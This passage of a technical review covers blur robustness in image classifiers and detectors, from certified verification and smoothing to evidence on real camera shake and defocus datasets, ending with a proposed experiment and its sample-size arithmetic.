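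Adversarial training of a deblurring network has shown almost no benefit for defocus. Huang and colleagues added AdvBokeh pictures to the training data of IFAN, a network that removes defocus blur. The similarity of its output to the sharp photographs rose from 25.37 to 25.38 decibels, which means the typical pixel error fell by about 0.02 brightness levels out of 255. A second similarity measure barely changed, and a third, which compares pictures by a neural network's features, got slightly worse.

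Huang and colleagues take the result as evidence that adversarial pictures improve deblurring, but a change this small could come from the additional training alone. They don't compare it with the same fine-tuning on ordinary or randomly blurred pictures. If the attack mostly hides noise in the picture, as the depth-map calculations suggest, there is also little reason to expect training on it to help a network remove real defocus.

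## Proving robustness to a whole range of blurs

A model that withstands every attack tried may still fail on a blur that the search missed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that adversarial training gives no guarantee either, and that researchers can measure its benefit only against known attacks. Certified robustness requires a proof that no blur in the allowed set changes the model's answer on a given picture.

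### How a verifier finds a proof

A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It starts with the whole set of allowed inputs and calculates limits on each layer's output in turn, ending with the final scores. If those limits show that the correct label has the highest score for every input in the set, the proof is complete.

These limits can be too loose to prove anything. Suppose a blur strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1, two units inside the network output $a=s$ and $b=1-s$, and the correct label beats its closest rival by $m=a+b-0.4$. The true margin is always 0.6. But a verifier that keeps only a separate range for each unit has to allow for $a$ and $b$ both being 0, which can't actually happen. Splitting the range of $s$ in half solves the problem:

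| Range of $s$ | Lowest $a$ | Lowest $b$ | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both halves now have a positive margin, so the answer is safe for every $s$. If one half had failed, the verifier would have split it again. Splitting works well for one parameter but not for thousands of pixels that can all vary separately.

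Better verifiers also carry formulas from layer to layer. With $a=s$ and $b=1-s$, the two terms cancel and the margin is exactly 0.6 without any splitting. The formulas lose precision at units that replace negative values with zero, because the verifier has to bound the bend with straight lines.

A verification run can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an allowed blur that changes the answer), or with no result when time runs out. If there is no result, such a blur may or may not exist.

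### Blur as a straight line

Brückner and Lomuscio found a way to describe blur that suits these programs. They start from the identity kernel, which has a single weight of 1 at its centre and leaves the picture sharp, and move in a straight line to a full blur kernel $K$:

$$K(s) = (1-s)\,\mathrm{Id} + s\,K, \qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The weights sum to one at every $s$, and none is negative if $K$ has no negative weights. For a diagonal streak three pixels long, $K$ has three weights of 1/3, and the mixture is

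$$K(s)=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac{s}{3}&0&0\\0&1-\tfrac{2s}{3}&0\\0&0&\tfrac{s}{3}\end{bmatrix}$$

Convolution is linear, so blurring the picture $x$ with this kernel gives

$$x * K(s) = (1-s)\,x + s\,(x*K) = x + s\,(x*K - x)$$

If a pixel has brightness 90 and its two diagonal neighbours have 30 and 0, full blur gives it the average of the three, 40, so its value at strength $s$ is $90-50s$. Every other pixel also changes linearly from its sharp value to its blurred one, so the whole picture traces a line segment.

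A single linear layer in front of the network can represent this segment. Its only input is $s$, its weights are the differences $x*K-x$, and its constant term is the sharp picture. For a colour picture 32 pixels square, the layer has 3,072 weights, which can be computed with one ordinary convolution. The verifier then has to split the range of only one input instead of 3,072, and it starts with an exact formula for every pixel.

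An earlier method, from Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, allows any non-negative kernel whose weights sum to one. It finds the range of values each pixel could take under such kernels, but doesn't require the same kernel to produce every pixel. It therefore allows the same speckled pictures as using a separate kernel for each pixel. Next to an edge between brightness levels 0 and 90, this amounts to noise of up to 45 levels above or below the midpoint.

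On the benchmark networks that Brückner and Lomuscio tested, their method produced robustness proofs and the earlier method produced none. More computing time would probably not have helped the earlier method, since a network may actually misclassify the speckled pictures.

#### What the blurs in between look like

A real camera could produce the mixed motion kernels. For example, $s=0.5$ describes a camera that sweeps steadily along the streak but pauses at the centre for half the exposure.

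Such a mixture isn't always a shorter streak. Halfway between no blur and a 5-pixel streak, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, whereas a steady 3-pixel streak has three weights of 1/3. A proof for all mixtures between no blur and the 5-pixel streak therefore doesn't cover the 3-pixel streak.

For horizontal and vertical streaks, a chain of line segments can cover every blur length. If a partly covered pixel gets a proportionate weight, a 4-pixel streak has the weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which is exactly 37.5% of the 3-pixel streak plus 62.5% of the 5-pixel one. Every length from 3 to 5 pixels lies on the segment between those two streaks, and every shorter length lies on the segment from the sharp image to the 3-pixel streak. Two proofs therefore cover every length up to 5 pixels, and four cover every length up to 9.

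Defocus fits the method less well. Mixing a sharp picture with a disk-blurred copy leaves crisp edges with a haze around them, while a smaller focus error would soften the edges themselves.

### How many pictures pass

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) ran this kind of test with three verifiers. The networks had 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters and took inputs of 784 to 9,408 numbers. The largest input is equivalent to a colour image of only 56 by 56 pixels. The kernels were 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide, and each verifier had 30 seconds per case.

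For horizontal streaks, the verifier αβ-CROWN proved robustness in 169 of 300 cases, found counterexamples in 73 and left 58 undecided. NeuralSAT proved 183 and Venus 142, so the proved share depends partly on which verifier is used. NeuralSAT's proofs and αβ-CROWN's counterexamples together put the robust share between 61% and 76%.

Duong and colleagues describe the results as stable across angles, but αβ-CROWN found 105 counterexamples at 45 degrees, compared with 73 at 0 degrees and 81 at 90. This is probably because a square kernel, like ABBA's limit on shifts, allows longer streaks on the diagonal.

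All these cases start from pictures that the network classifies correctly, so the proved share is higher than certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which verifiers prove the answer robust. If a network had a clean accuracy of 70% and verifiers proved 56% of its correct answers, its certified accuracy would be 39%.

### Freeing the kernel and adding noise

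The method of Duong and colleagues, VeriDou, allows a much larger set. It gives each kernel weight its own range and adds independent noise $r$ to the pixels:

$$x + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(x*U_{ij}) + r$$

$U_{ij}$ is a kernel with a single 1 at position $(i,j)$, so it produces a shifted copy of the picture. The weight of that copy is $z_{ij}$. The expression is still linear in $z$ and $r$, so one layer in front of the network is again enough.

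Mixing a horizontal and a diagonal streak produces a shape with two arms, not a streak at an angle between them. VeriDou can instead let the values vary at every position that a streak crosses as it turns, so one proof covers all the angles. The proof also covers the uneven streaks made when a hand slows down near one end.

The next table shows αβ-CROWN's results for horizontal streaks as the set grew. The noise could change a pixel by up to 0.04, or about 10 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

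| Allowed changes | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from sharp to blurred | 169 (56.3%) | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel weights | 135 (45.0%) | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 (25.0%) | 163 | 62 |
| Free weights, noise on every pixel | 50 (16.7%) | 206 | 44 |

The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* highlights the fall from 56.3% to 16.7%. Of the 119 proofs lost, 34 were lost when the weights were allowed to vary and 85 when noise was added. Most of the fall therefore comes from combining blur with noise, so it doesn't measure how badly these networks handle blur.

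Even the free kernels aren't all camera blurs, because the formula doesn't require the weights to sum to one. In an example covering angles from 0 to 45 degrees, Duong and colleagues let 11 weights each range from 0 to 1/5. The weights can therefore sum to as much as 2.2, which would brighten a grey of 100 to 220, so some of the extra counterexamples may come from changes in brightness. The counterexamples were similar to the original pictures on two automatic similarity scores, but neither score measures whether a camera could have produced them.

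A small change to the formula would keep the brightness constant:

$$x + \sum_{(i,j)\neq\text{centre}} z_{ij}\,(x*U_{ij} - x)$$

The original picture now loses whatever weight a shifted copy gains, so overall brightness doesn't change. For a horizontal 5-pixel streak, the four outer weights could each range from 0 to 1/5, leaving the centre with at least 1/5. This set has only four free numbers but still includes streaks with gaps. Using this set on the same pictures would show how much harm uneven blur does by itself.

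The range of angles also needs a fairer comparison. For streaks from 0 to 30 degrees, αβ-CROWN proved 189 of 270 cases (70%) with mixtures of fixed kernels and 98 (36%) with free weights. The mixtures should be harder to prove than any one fixed streak, because they should include each streak at full strength. But αβ-CROWN proved only 148 to 169 of 300 cases (49% to 56%) for the separate streaks, so the two experiments probably used different cases or limits.

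Larger sets also take longer to check. In a test with kernels of arbitrary shape, αβ-CROWN left 87 of 300 cases undecided when a fifth of the weights were free, and 168 when all of them were. The number of cases where it found a counterexample fell from 81 to 58. If the larger set contained the smaller one, at least 81 cases still had counterexamples, so the verifier must have run out of time before finding some of them.

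### A blur formula from a sensor maker

The wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* shows how hard proofs become with a more faithful blur model. In its infrared images, a distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread varies slightly between sensors. The test checks whether the detector still reports the fire for every allowed spread, intensity and position within the pixel.

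The sensor maker's formula is too complicated for current verifiers, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The network's error on their validation data was below the sensor's noise. However, the proofs apply to the network rather than the formula, and proving that the network stays accurate everywhere is still future work.

The detector has only 92,481 parameters and takes 25×25-pixel crops as input, but αβ-CROWN still left 1,251 cases undecided with four hours on a graphics card for each crop. It proved robustness in 548 cases and found counterexamples in 212. A proof took 2.2 hours on average, while a counterexample took 44 seconds.

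The published average over all cases is 36 minutes, but this matches the total only if the undecided cases took no time. If each undecided case took four hours, the average was 3.1 hours and the whole experiment took about 6,200 hours of computing.

The same detector was much easier to check when only the fire's brightness varied. The goal was to check whether a brighter fire ever lowers the detector's confidence, and a linear layer with one input can represent the change in brightness. αβ-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each, on ordinary processors. This property differs from the one in the blur test, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests why the one-parameter line is so useful.

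### Depth and moving objects

The blur methods of Brückner and Lomuscio and of Duong and colleagues use one kernel for the whole picture, so they can't represent separately moving objects or differences in depth. The straight-line method doesn't actually need a shared kernel, though. Its end point can be any blurred picture $b$:

$$x + s\,(b-x)$$

A renderer could make the blurred picture $b$ with separate movements for a car and the street, or with a depth map, and the verifier would still have to search over just one number. A proof would cover every mixture of the sharp picture and $b$, but other movements would need their own proofs.

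Another approach is to prove robustness to camera movement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a task based on 3D models of rooms. The camera moves very slightly along one axis or turns about another, and the task records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes. A verifier must prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image within those ranges.

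The task concerns changes of view, but its proofs also cover motion blur. A blurred pixel is an average of the values the pixel takes during the movement, so it can't lie outside their range. The proofs therefore hold for any blur the camera could record while moving within the tested limits, no matter how its speed varies. They also account for near objects blurring more than far ones, because the 3D model includes their depth.

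This approach has the same drawback as the earlier free-kernel method. Giving each pixel its own range also allows speckled pictures, so the approach can work only for very small movements. The competition's pictures are 32 × 56 pixels, and its networks have four or six layers.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) keeps more of the connection between pixels. It limits each pixel's value with linear functions of the camera's position, and its case study is a runway classifier. A homography describes how a flat surface looks from different positions, so the method suits a runway better than a crowded street.

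### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Certified training aims to produce models whose predictions a verifier can prove robust (Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). It typically lowers an upper bound on the worst loss in the allowed set, whereas adversarial training searches for that worst loss and can stop well below it.

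*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) extends certified training to blur. Its main motivation is motion blur from a shaking camera, which might cause a vision system in a critical application to fail.

The cost in clean accuracy is better documented for noise. Some methods mix the two losses:

$$L = (1-c)\,J_{\text{attack}} + c\,J_{\text{limit}}$$

The first term is the loss on an example found by a search, and the second is the verifier's upper limit on the loss. A larger $c$ gives more weight to provable answers and usually lowers clean accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared four methods at many settings of this trade-off. For noise of up to 8 levels out of 255, SABR did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was high. A single pair of accuracy figures can therefore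 make either method look better.

Training for blur could reduce clean accuracy less than training for noise, because the straight-line set has only one free number, the blur strength. This benefit depends largely on how the training computes its limits. For example, a 3-pixel streak lowers the brightness of a one-pixel-wide white line from 90 to 30. If the training keeps only a range for each pixel, it treats that 60-level drop as if it were noise, and the network has to resist far more than blur. Dividing the blur strength into ten pieces and training on one at a time would reduce the range to 6 levels.

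A useful test would be to train one network this way and another on random blur strengths from the same line, then compare their clean accuracy and the share of pictures for which a verifier can prove robustness. Ordinary training on blur may already make robustness provable for many pictures.

### Guarantees from many random blurs

Smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with much larger networks. It blurs a picture many times at random strengths, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common prediction. *TSS* (2021) applies this to Gaussian blur and other image changes, and it gave useful guarantees on ImageNet.

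It relies on the fact that applying Gaussian blur to a picture twice has the same effect as applying it once with the sum of the two variances, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If an attacker adds variance $\alpha$ and the system adds a random variance $\beta$, the network receives a picture blurred with variance $\alpha+\beta$.

Let $\beta$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so that weak blurs are the most common, and let $p$ be the network's chance of a correct answer on a randomly blurred copy of the sharp picture. The attack removes all total variances below $\alpha$ and makes those above it more likely by a factor of $e^{\alpha/\mu}$. In the worst case, every wrong answer lies above $\alpha$. The correct label still wins the vote if

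$$(1-p)\,e^{\alpha/\mu} < \tfrac12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha < \mu\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

For example, suppose the average variance is 4, or a standard deviation of 2 pixels. If the network is right on 95% of the copies, the guarantee extends to a variance of 9.2, or a standard deviation of about 3 pixels. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network.

The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee could be wrong. If the network is correct on all 1,000 random copies, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* objects that probabilistic guarantees aren't enough for safety-critical uses, because some certificates will be false. But more samples can make a false certificate very unlikely. With 2,000 correct copies, the same limit on $p$ holds with a one-in-a-million chance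 of error, though this takes 2,000 runs of the network for one picture.

A more serious limitation for camera blur is that streaks don't combine as Gaussian blurs do. Applying a 3-pixel streak twice gives the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, whereas a longer steady streak has equal weights. Two defocus disks don't combine into a larger disk either. A certificate for Gaussian blur therefore doesn't cover motion blur or defocus. For changes that don't combine this way, such as rotation, *TSS* also has to bound how much the picture can change between the sampled values.

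Smoothing can also lower accuracy on sharp pictures, because the vote uses blurred copies even when the input is sharp. The network needs training on blur to recognise those copies, and stronger random blur extends the guarantee only if the network stays accurate on it. The guarantee applies to the whole voting system, so it doesn't hold for a single run of the network.

The verifiers' proofs have a different practical limit, since each one starts from a known sharp picture. A moving car's camera may record only a blurred one, so the proof can't be done. Engineers can still use these proofs to test a model on a collection of sharp pictures before installing it, but the results don't automatically extend to new scenes.

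## Testing on photographs with real camera shake and focus errors

Software generated almost all the blur in the tests so far, including the blur in ImageNet-C. Real camera blur differs from it in several ways, so a model that handles one may not handle the other. The few tests on real photographs suggest that models improve much less on real blur than on software blur.

### What software blur leaves out

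In *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a camera that records real blur along with the sharp pictures needed to simulate it. A beam splitter sends light from one lens to two sensors. While someone holds the device by hand, the first sensor records a single blurred picture over 0.1 seconds. During that time, the second sensor takes nine sharp pictures with exposures of 0.005 seconds each. Averaging the nine gives software blur of the same scene under the same hand shake, so any remaining difference between the two blurred pictures comes from how the blur was produced.

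The nine sharp pictures cover only 0.045 of the 0.1 seconds, so averaging them turns a moving point of light into a row of dashes, while the real photograph shows an unbroken streak.

Bright lights cause a larger error. Suppose a lamp is ten times brighter than the sensor can record, and its image moves over ten pixels. Each pixel gets a tenth of the light, which is still enough to fill it, so the camera records a white streak. Software starts from a picture in which the lamp is recorded only at the sensor's maximum. Spreading that recorded light over ten pixels gives a grey streak with a stored value of about 90 out of 255.

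Real and software blur also differ in noise. A camera's noise arises while the sensor collects and reads out the light, so a blurred photograph still has crisp grain. Averaging nine frames to simulate blur reduces random noise to a third, so the result has less grain than a real blurred photograph. Finally, a camera balances the colours, fills in the colour values that each pixel lacks, and applies a brightness curve after the blur has occurred, whereas most software blurs a picture that has already gone through these steps.

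The common test sets reproduce only some of the effects of real camera shake and focus errors. GoPro, the most widely used set made by averaging video frames, blends 7 to 13 consecutive frames, according to *Take a Prior from Other Tasks for Severe Blur Removal* (2023). *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses a depth map to blur a single photograph. It simulates motion blur by moving a virtual camera through the scene, so that near objects smear more than far ones, and defocus by blurring each layer of depth by a different amount.

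| Feature of real blur | ImageNet-C | GoPro | 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved camera path | No | Yes | Possible |
| Motion blur that varies with depth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moving objects | No | Yes | No |
| Defocus | Same everywhere | No | Varies with depth |
| Highlights beyond the sensor's limit | No | No | No |
| Noise that arises after the blur | No | No | No |
| Camera processing after the blur | No | Brightness curve, in one version | No |

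ImageNet-C and 3D Common Corruptions add noise to sharp pictures, as a separate corruption from blur. Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their defocus against 200 pictures from Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. This is good agreement, but software produced both versions, so the check didn't compare the simulated defocus with blur from a real lens.

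Rim and colleagues tested which omissions matter by training the same deblurring network on different versions of the blur and scoring its output on real blurred photographs. A higher score means the output is closer to the sharp picture.

| Training pictures | Score on real blur (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Real blur | 32.53 |
| Average of nine frames | 30.90 |
| Average of 65 frames, with the gaps filled in by software | 30.20 |
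| The same, with simple noise | 31.77 |
| The same, with sensor noise, highlights and camera processing | 32.06 |

Filling the gaps between frames made the result worse at first, because averaging more frames removes even more noise. Adding simple noise then recovered 1.57 of the 2.33 decibels separating this version from real blur.

The path of the blur mattered less than one might expect. In another test, Rim and colleagues blurred each of GoPro's sharp frames with a single random kernel applied across the whole picture. A network trained on these frames, with highlights, noise and camera processing added, scored 30.75 decibels on real photographs from the RealBlur collection. Training on RealBlur's own photographs gave 30.79, and training with the random kernels but without the additions gave 29.28. Simple kernels like those used in attacks may therefore be adequate for training if the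 rest of the camera is simulated realistically.

Shrinking a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 224 averages about 73 pixels into one, which removes most of the grain. It does less to hide the missing highlights, so they may matter more than grain when a classifier is used at night.

### Collections of real blur

For recognition, the most direct test is Real Blurry Images, a dataset from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The published results don't separate camera shake, moving subjects and defocus. It is also hard to tell which errors are due to blur, because the dataset has no sharp photographs of the same objects.

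Deblurring datasets pair each blurred photograph with a sharp one but have no object labels. RealBlur contains 4,738 pairs, taken in low light with one camera model and an exposure of half a second. BSD has much shorter exposures of 8 to 24 milliseconds. RSBlur, made with the two-sensor camera above, has 13,358 blurred photographs of 697 outdoor scenes. An older set, described in *Assessing the Role of Datasets in the Generalization of Motion Deblurring Methods* (2022), used a robot to replay 12 recordings of hand shake in front of a flat scene. All of these can be used to test whether a classifier gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, but measuring accuracy would require labeling the sharp ones first.

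Results on real blur from one camera may not hold for another. On BSD, the deblurring network scored 33.35 decibels after training on BSD but only 29.67 after training on RealBlur. Training on GoPro with highlights and noise added in software gave 31.41, so carefully made software blur was better training data than real blur from a different camera. Rim and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to differences in camera processing. The difference in exposure time probably contributes too.

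Tests on moving objects require other sources of images. *BARD-GS* (2025) filmed moving scenes with two synchronised cameras, one with an exposure of 1/24 of a second and the other 1/240. For *BOCCHI*, Chen et al. (2026) took 633 photographs with five cameras and had people mark the blurred regions, so the photographs suit tests of blur detection. *GS-RealBlur* (2026) uses 3D reconstruction to pair blurred and sharp pictures. The method handles only static scenes, so the researchers add patches of blurred moving objects afterwards.

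In *Defocus Deblurring Using Dual-Pixel Data*, Abuolaim and Brown (2020) photographed 500 scenes twice, once with a wide aperture and once with a small one that kept everything in focus. Their camera's dual-pixel sensor also recorded two slightly different views through the lens, which help to estimate the blur. A later dataset, from *Improving Single-Image Defocus Deblurring* (2021), has 2,353 scenes at apertures from f/4 to f/22, but only one main picture per scene, so there are no sharp counterparts for comparison.

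Changing the aperture blurs the background more than the subject, whereas *RealX3D* (2025) covers the case where the whole picture is out of focus. The researchers normally focused at 3 to 5 m, but for these pictures they deliberately focused at 0.6 m or 0.4 m. With the 50 mm f/1.8 lens from the first section, focusing at 0.6 m would blur an object at 4 m by a radius of 1.07 mm, about 7 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. This is six times the blur from focusing at 2 m, so the dataset tests large focus errors better than everyday ones. Its motion blur comes from a 3D reconstruction, not from a moving camera.

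#### Camera settings without much blur

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed 2,000 labelled pictures displayed on a screen, using many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and light sensitivity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

Slow shutters and wide apertures blur ordinary photographs, but in this test set they mainly change the exposure and noise, because the camera photographs a still picture on a flat screen. The brightest and darkest settings differ by a factor of about 160,000, enough to turn many pictures almost white or black. ImageNet-ES Diverse, introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), adds 192,000 photographs taken under more kinds of light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these show printed pictures, which are also flat.

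The ImageNet-ES results are still a reason to be cautious about relying on ImageNet-C. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with and without AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix makes random simple changes to copies of a picture and blends them, and DeepAugment passes pictures through image-processing networks with distorted weights. The two methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Another ResNet-50 with the same augmentations did much better on ImageNet-ES than an ordinary one, but it had also been trained on more photographs, which may explain the gain.

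### How much improvement carries over

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten networks on both software blur and Real Blurry Images. Every row in the table except the last uses ResNet-50. The figures are error rates, and the ImageNet-C column is the average over that benchmark's four kinds of blur.

| Training or network | Sharp | ImageNet-C blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
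| Adversarial noise | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Random speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Pictures in the style of artworks | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Pretraining on a larger ImageNet | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| Self-attention layers | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

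Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real blur, because everything that helped on one also helped on the other. The two rankings agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the improvement differs in size. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut errors by about 20 points on software blur and by only 7 on real blur.

Pretraining and the larger network kept about two thirds of their improvement when tested on real blur, while the combined augmentations kept about a third. Some of augmentation's benefit may be specific to software corruptions, although neither augmentation method trains on ImageNet-C's own blurs. Kar and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their depth-based corruptions, where adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much less than on ImageNet-C.

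Adversarial noise training raised the error by 12.9 points on real blur and by 22.3 points on sharp pictures, so the network had become worse at recognition in general. This is a reason not to use noise training against blur, but it isn't evidence about adversarial blur training, which uses blurred pictures instead.

A broader comparison, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), also found that results on software corruptions predict results on real ones. Its real photographs show night, fog, rain and snow, so the finding may not apply to camera shake or focus errors.

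#### Detecting objects in shaky photographs

Training on random blur helps with real camera shake. Sayed and Brostow trained the detector Faster R-CNN with their random shake kernels and tested it on RealBlur, measuring mean average precision (higher is better).

| Detector | Sharp | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 29.0 |
| Trained on short and long random blur | 40.9 | 35.6 |
| The same, with AugMix's brightness and colour changes | 42.8 | 36.8 |
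| Trained on sharp pictures and short random blur | 42.9 | 35.2 |
| The same, with AugMix's brightness and colour changes | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Choice of specialised detectors for each picture | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| Original, after deblurring the picture | 31.5 | 28.8 |

Training on blur of all lengths closed about half the gap between blurred and sharp pictures but lowered the score on sharp ones by 1.5 points. Training on short blur alone did almost as well on the blurred pictures and didn't lower the score on sharp ones. But on GoPro and another set of averaged video, short-blur training lowered the score on sharp frames by 1 to 2 points, compared with 3 to 5 for training on all lengths.

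This is a reason to be cautious about adversarial training, because searching for high loss tends to select the longest blurs allowed. Choosing among specialised detectors, which requires an extra network to estimate the blur, did no better on real blur than using the best single detector.

RealBlur has no object labels, so Sayed and Brostow used another detector's output on the sharp pictures as the correct answer. The scores therefore measure agreement with that detector, even where it is wrong. The gains are large enough that its mistakes probably don't change the conclusion, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

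Evidence on real defocus is more limited. Kar and colleagues trained a model to estimate the orientation of surfaces, adding depth-based blur and lighting changes to its training. Its error on the After Effects pictures was 4.9, compared with 6.5 after training on ImageNet-C's corruptions alone. They also tried it on photographs from a real camera, but judged those results only by eye. *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024) trained a model on software-generated blur to find pictures of the same object. Its test on real blur also lacks an accuracy figure, and shows example results for a ball in a football video.

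#### Vision-language models

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of products in photographs without quality problems and 75% in photographs with them. When a photograph had several problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69%.

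The problems include bad framing and rotation as well as blur, so the 23-point drop does not measure the effect of blur alone. A statistical model can estimate each flaw's effect separately, as *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) did for CLIP. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) provides the necessary labels for 39,181 photographs by blind people. It labelled the flaws in each photograph and whether a sighted person could still recognise the content, so pictures with unrecognisable content can be left out. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

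The larger and more recent tests mostly go back to generating blur in software. *SpaceDG* (2026), which tests how well multimodal models understand space in degraded pictures, renders its motion blur and defocus from 3D scenes. This blur accounts for depth and averages light correctly, but it doesn't come from a real camera.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a classifier or object detector on blur found by searching for high loss and then measured its accuracy on real blur. Guo and colleagues' improvement on ImageNet-C doesn't measure accuracy on real blur, because software generates that benchmark's blur too. *AdvBlur* tests on images from different real eye cameras, and Gao and colleagues call their training adversarial, but both use fixed filters instead of searching for high-loss blur. Zuo's drone tracker was trained with a blur generator and tested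 on real drone video, but the comparison with Wu's tracker doesn't isolate the effect of the blur.

An experiment with four versions of the same pretrained network could decide whether the search is worthwhile. The three versions trained on blur would use the same allowed blur set and keep half of their pictures sharp. Picking the worst of nine random blurs takes as much computation as three gradient steps. Either one makes a blurred picture four times as expensive to train on, or 2.5 times on average when half the pictures stay sharp. For the same compute, the simpler methods can therefore go through the data more often:

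| Training | Passes through the data |
|---|---|
| No blur | 10 |
| One random blur per picture | 10 |
| Worst of nine random blurs | 4 |
| Three gradient steps from a random blur | 4 |

Each network would then be tested on sharp pictures, software blur, real shake and real defocus. The difference between the first two networks measures the effect of ordinary blur training. If the worst-of-nine network beats the random one, harder examples are worth the extra computation, and if the gradient network beats both, gradients are worth it too. A gain on software blur but not on real photographs would mean that the search had mostly taught the network to handle blur specific to the software.

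None of the collections above combines object labels, a sharp version of each photograph, and separate sets for shake and defocus, so the test photographs would have to be new. A photographer could take each object once sharp on a tripod, once hand-held at about 1/15 of a second, and once with the focus set to a known wrong distance. To keep long exposures from becoming too bright, Rim and colleagues put a filter that passes 5% of the light over their slow sensor. Volunteers should also name the objects in the blurred photographs, so that the networks' results can be reported separately for pictures people can still recognise.

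#### How many photographs it needs

If a network gets half of 1,000 photographs wrong, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1{,}000}}\approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points either way. For the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of this size, the margin is 4.4 points.

Testing both networks on the same photographs narrows it, because a picture that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the first network gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The margin for the difference is then

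$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the first network alone is right on 60 of the 1,000 photographs and the second alone on 40, their accuracies differ by 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.0 points. Testing each network on a separate set of 1,000 photographs would give a margin of 4.4 points, and each set would need about 5,000 photographs to bring it down to 2.0.

The 7-point gain from combining DeepAugment and AugMix on Real Blurry Images is clear even without pairing. But AugMix alone, DeepAugment alone, pretraining and the larger network are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. The published error rates don't include $b$ and $c$, which researchers could report without further testing.

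The gain from a search may be small. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's random and searched training differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on ordinary corruptions. If two networks disagree on 10% of the photographs, as in the example, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 4,000 photographs, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 15,000.

These numbers assume that every photograph shows a different object or scene. RSBlur's 3,360 test photographs come from only 174 scenes, and 20 shots of one bicycle are much less informative than shots of 20 bicycles. When several photographs share a scene, the margin of error should come from resampling whole scenes. Each kind of training also needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same method can differ by as much as the gain the experiment is meant to detect.
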